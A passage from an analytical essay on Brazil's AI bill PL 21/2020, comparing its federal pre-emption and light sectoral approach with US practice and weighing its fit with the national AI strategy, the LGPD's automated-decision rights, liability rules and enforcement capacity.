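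The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each of these steps, arguing that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. This is the standard view of the president's powers under the Constitution. The FTC's position is less clear because valid federal regulations can override state law, but a policy statement is not a regulation. No court had decided the Colorado question before the state replaced its act in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notifying people. EPIC says the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may therefore have had some effect without a ruling, though Elon Musk's company xAI was also suing the state.

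Congress could settle the matter, but has not. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was aimed at state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

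Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard could follow.

Art. 9 would have given Brazil the uniformity that the White House has been seeking for a year. Combined with Art. 6, however, it would have had a different effect from light federal regulation in the US, because a US state can step in when Washington declines to regulate, as Colorado did in 2024, while a Brazilian state that found the federal rules too weak could not have. Art. 9 was perhaps not much of a change, if Brazil's Constitution already ruled out state AI laws, but it makes the bill compare less favorably with the US approach.

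### The case for the lighter model

The best practical argument for sectoral regulation is that a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a general AI authority would. Chun and colleagues argue that experienced specialists can turn broad goals into clearer, faster and more effective enforcement, whereas the EU's abstract rules leave much of the difficult work for later. They accept that regulating by sector makes the American approach less coherent.

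In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, published in the Brazilian administration journal BAR, Serra, Scafuto and Serra Vieira (2025) compared AI regulation in the EU, the US, the UK, China, Brazil, India, Mexico and Chile. They coded 52 documents published between 2018 and 2025 for four influences on behaviour: law, technical design, markets and social norms. They concluded that adaptive and sectoral models, such as those of the US, the UK and Chile, support innovation better than prescriptive or fragmented ones.

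Coding policy documents can show how countries regulate, but not whether the regulation caused more innovation. For that, the paper relies on investment figures, including $67.9 billion for AI in the US in 2023 and $8 billion in the EU in 2024. It suggests that compliance costs may explain part of the gap. This seems doubtful, because most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI had not taken effect, and the US has far more venture capital. China, which the paper describes as the most state-controlled of the eight, attracted $15.1 billion in 2023. The classification is also a problem, because the paper counts the US among the successful models but places it at the fragmented end of its chart.

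The study's argument about state capacity is more convincing, though it assesses PL 2338/2023, not PL 21/2020. The study warns that Brazil would copy European rules without the money, technical staff and coordination to enforce them.

 They recommend a gradual mixture of principles, sandboxes and flexible enforcement, which has a fair amount in common with the approved text.

But Serra and colleagues also warn that the American model relies on mature institutions, legal stability and deep markets, and could widen regulatory gaps in countries without them. Art. 6 would have added to that risk, because even an understaffed Brazilian regulator would have had to meet all the article's conditions before writing any AI rules.

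## How did it fit Brazil's AI strategy and data protection law?

When Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020, Brazil's science ministry was consulting the public on a national AI strategy, and the country's data protection law, the LGPD, was eighteen months old. The bill fit the strategy fairly well, partly because both were general. Its fit with the LGPD was more contentious because that law already gave people rights against automated decisions.

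### The strategy

The consultation on the *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (EBIA) ran from December 2019 to March 2020. According to Belli and colleagues, a group of experts wrote questions on nine themes. Three themes applied to the whole strategy: legislation, regulation and ethical use; governance; and international aspects. The other six were education, the workforce, research and entrepreneurship, AI in government, AI in industry, and public security. The consultation received 920 contributions.

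Brazil adopted its AI strategy, EBIA, in April 2021 and issued the final version in July, with 73 actions across nine themes. Most of the actions had nobody assigned to carry them out. For instance, EBIA included codes of conduct on collecting and using data, but nobody was named to write them. The strategy also had no budget, precise deadlines or clear measures of success. Some observers were glad that Brazil had a strategy at all, but Belli and colleagues thought it read more like a letter of intentions than a plan.

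In its 2021 comments on the original text, Data Privacy Brasil noted that the bill's supporters expressly presented it as a way to carry out EBIA's legislative theme. This can't have been Bismarck's original purpose, since his bill was fourteen months older than the strategy.

Still, the bill and EBIA had a lot in common. Both drew on the OECD's principles and aimed to promote innovation and the use of AI in government. Art. 7 of the approved text, for example, directed public bodies to make their AI systems interoperable so they could exchange information. EBIA's call for "innovative approaches to regulatory supervision" also resembles the bill's support for regulatory sandboxes.

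Belli and colleagues nevertheless found the bill's aims poorly aligned with EBIA's. They complained that the bill omitted or generalised about matters such as education, the environment and the protection of children. They were right about children, whom the approved text never mentions. The text lists environmental protection among its aims and encourages new teaching methods, but requires no specific action on either.

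Public security was a bigger gap. It was one of EBIA's nine themes, but the LGPD leaves data processing done solely for public security to a separate law, and the approved text set no specific limits on police use of AI. These documents contained little that specifically addressed arrests caused by facial recognition errors.

Critics also said that the ministry and the Chamber had given little weight to public input. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* repeats this criticism and wrongly adds that the Chamber passed the bill without public hearings. According to Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, Data Privacy Brasil's founder, Bruno Bioni, spoke at a hearing, and Canziani requested several in May 2021. She invited universities as well as industry groups such as Brasscom. Figueira and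 colleagues' more serious complaint is that opponents of state regulation captured the discussion, and that Canziani's version aimed for as little regulation as possible.

### What the LGPD already gave people

The LGPD covers almost any use of personal data, so it applies to a great deal of AI. It came fully into force in August 2021, a month before the Chamber's vote. According to the ANPD's English translation, *Brazilian Data Protection Law* (2024), people have the right to find out whether an organisation is using their data, see the data, correct mistakes, and complain to a consumer protection body or to the ANPD, which enforces the law.

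Art. 20 is the most important provision for AI. It lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and were made solely by automated processing, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. On request, the organisation responsible must also give clear information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds the information on those grounds, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. Belli and colleagues consider Art. 20 potentially more forceful than the equivalent EU rule, because it covers any automated decision that affects any of a person's interests.

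The LGPD does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review of an automated decision. Congress passed a paragraph requiring this in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. In the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), he argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also expected it to interfere with credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

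The argument about start-ups was weaker than it seemed, because the vetoed paragraph required the ANPD to consider an organisation's nature and size, or how much data it processed, when regulating these reviews. The authority could perhaps have eased the rules for small companies. But the central bank and several ministries supported the veto, including the science ministry, which later adopted EBIA. Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019, which meant that another machine could do the review, as Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) pointed out.

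### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a personal loan. A model trained on past customers' repayments turns her down within seconds, and no employee looks at her application.

The LGPD lets a bank use a credit applicant's data to protect credit without her consent, but she keeps her other rights. If the bank refuses her credit, she can ask to see the data, have errors corrected free of charge, such as a paid debt still listed as owed, and request a review of the refusal. She can also ask what criteria and procedures the bank used. If the bank cites trade secrets, she can complain to the ANPD, which may audit the bank's model but does not have to.

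Even with these rights, the bank could use similar software for the review and could still refuse the loan. If an employee had approved the original refusal with a quick click, the bank might argue that the decision was not "solely" automated, so Art. 20 did not apply.

The bill would have added little for bank customers to the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. It would have given them a right to know a model's general criteria only where there was a relevant risk to fundamental rights, whereas the LGPD already entitled them to the criteria for a decision without that condition. The LGPD also already required banks to identify themselves. The bill would have required a bank to tell customers if it was using a chatbot to communicate with them.

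The bill's transparency right was a possible improvement because it did not depend on a request. The bank might therefore have had to publish its general criteria, which would have helped people who never think to ask. But the bill included no right to a review, by a person or a machine.

The bill might not have applied to the bank's system. Many lenders have used scorecards that award a fixed number of points for income, years in the same job and so on. The bill exempted automation that follows preset rules and cannot learn, whereas Art. 20 of the LGPD makes no such distinction. In written comments on the AI bills before the Senate, Sarlet, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022) asked the panel of jurists to delete the exemption, pointing out that it would exclude systems widely recognised as AI, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

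### Did the bill contradict existing law?

Belli and colleagues argued that the bill contradicted both consumer law and the LGPD. Their main evidence concerns two LGPD protections, non-discrimination and transparency. The LGPD defines non-discrimination as the "impossibility" of processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, while the approved text asked only for "mitigation of the possibility" of using AI for such purposes. The bill also set a risk threshold for transparency that Art. 20 of the LGPD does not have.

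The bank's model might mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom are black. Under the bill, the bank could have said that it had tested the model and reduced the disparity, and that mitigation required nothing more. To rule out this kind of defence, IRIS, the internet research institute, argued that the law should leave no gap, even an implicit one, in AI providers' duty to avoid discriminatory uses.

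The LGPD's wording also has a weakness. It refers to discriminatory *purposes*, so the bank could say it only wanted to predict repayments. The bill's principle of "search for neutrality" was better aimed at this problem because it covered unlawful bias in the systems themselves, but it was only a recommendation.

"Contradiction", however, is too strong a word for the conflict Belli and colleagues describe. Art. 4(XV) of the approved text makes "alignment" with the LGPD, the consumer code and other laws one of the foundations of AI in Brazil, a clause missing from Bismarck's original list. The transparency right in Art. 5 also applies "unless otherwise provided by law". A court would probably have tried to read the statutes together, and a bank could have obeyed both by following the stricter rule.

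But Art. 4(XV) would not have established which law prevails in a conflict. It is one of fifteen foundations, alongside free enterprise and the freedom of business models. In Brazil, a later statute displaces an earlier one that is incompatible with it, so a lender would have had reason to argue that Congress had set a softer standard for AI. The argument might well have failed, but the borrower would have had to pay a lawyer to answer it. Congress could have avoided this with a sentence preserving all existing rights under the LGPD.

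The bill's trade-secret exceptions are a weaker ground for complaint, because the LGPD has several of its own, including one in Art. 20. But the LGPD also lets the ANPD audit a system for discrimination if a company refuses to explain it. The approved text created no equivalent power, only the right to request security information in high-risk cases. ICNL warned that the AI bills before the Senate required so little transparency that it might be impossible to tell when a system was breaking the law.

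Critics had good reason to protect the existing laws, which had already been used successfully against a company using AI. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the consumer organisation Idec sued ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. Idec won under consumer law, and ViaQuatro was fined R$500,000.

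### Who would pay for harm?

Art. 6(VI) of the approved text made fault-based liability the default for AI. At the Chamber's hearings, experts and civil society groups objected that this would put the burden of proof on victims and could encourage developers to be careless. Belli and colleagues compared this burden to what Roman jurists called *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof. A victim may not know that AI was involved, let alone which of several companies made the mistake.

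Canziani partly addressed this objection in her final version. Under §3, companies would be liable to consumers without proof of fault. Under §4, public bodies and private providers of public services would be liable for harm their agents caused, and fault would matter only if they later tried to recover the money from the person responsible. Belli and colleagues connect these exceptions with the objections at the hearings, so public input seems to have made some difference.

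The refused borrower is a consumer, so she would not have had to prove the bank was negligent. She could still have had trouble with §3's limit on each company's share of the liability. If a credit bureau had supplied the wrong data and a software firm had built the model, the bank could have argued that it owed her only part of the damages. She might then have had to pursue the other two separately.

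The default rule would have mattered most to people outside both exceptions, such as job applicants. Even then, it would have applied only "unless otherwise provided for in Law". Art. 42 of the LGPD lets a judge reverse the burden of proof for people whose claims seem true, which could have helped an applicant who sued over misuse of her data. Brazil's Civil Code also imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities, though courts would have had to decide which uses of AI this covered. These rules weaken the "impossible proof" objection, but they would not have helped everyone.

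Belli and colleagues accepted that fault-based liability might suit some cases but objected to making it the standard for such a diverse technology. They preferred several sets of rules that would account for the system's use, risk and autonomy, the company's role and the user's vulnerability.

This seems better than the approach of PL 5051/2019, an older Senate bill that would have made all automated decisions subsidiary to human ones and held the human supervisor liable for damage. But with several sets of rules, companies would find it harder to predict which one applied to them, and legal certainty was one of the main reasons Bismarck and Canziani gave for passing a law.

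### Who would have enforced it?

The approved text left enforcement to existing sector bodies. In the loan example, the central bank supervises the lender, the ANPD enforces the LGPD, and consumer agencies handle complaints. The bill did not designate a lead body among them. Belli and colleagues assumed the ANPD alone would have to develop any AI rules on data protection.

They doubted that the ANPD could. It dated only from November 2020 and had only just gained independence from the president's office. It had recently grown from 36 to 72 staff, but people who worked there in July 2022 informally estimated that only two or three had a technical background. Many parts of the LGPD still needed guidance. For example, nobody had explained how a lender could give "clear and adequate" information about a model with a vast number of variables.

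The ANPD also played only a small role in EBIA's governance. The science ministry had set up a committee to turn the strategy's actions into concrete measures. At its first meeting, in May 2021, 42% of the participants came from government and about 25% from business associations. The ANPD did not appear until the fourth meeting. It was missing from the working group on legislation, regulation and ethical use, whose members included Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The committee's 2021 report mentioned the ANPD twice, both times about the need to invite it. Belli and colleagues asked to attend the closed meetings but received no reply.

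Other proposals included stronger supervision. During the EBIA consultation, a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas suggested an independent regulator that could review and license automated decision systems. Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues, in *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20*, accepted self-regulation but wanted public oversight of it. Under their additions to Canziani's rewrite, an industry body would need a complaints platform and independent analysts before the science ministry could recognise it, and would have to report to the ministry every six months. Companies would also have to analyse the impact of high-risk systems and document them before use. Under the approved text, sector bodies were to "recognize self-regulatory institutions", but the text set no conditions for doing so.

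Even if Art. 4(XV) had fully preserved the LGPD, the right to review in Art. 20 would still have been difficult to apply to AI. In May 2025 the ANPD published a technical note summarising 124 contributions on AI and automated decisions. The lawyer Furtado (2025) wrote in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that it was still unclear how Art. 20 would work in practice for AI. Contributors were especially concerned about decisions on credit, employment and digital profiling. Many also wanted any required human review to be more than symbolic, and several said that a person must be able to understand the decision and reverse it if necessary.
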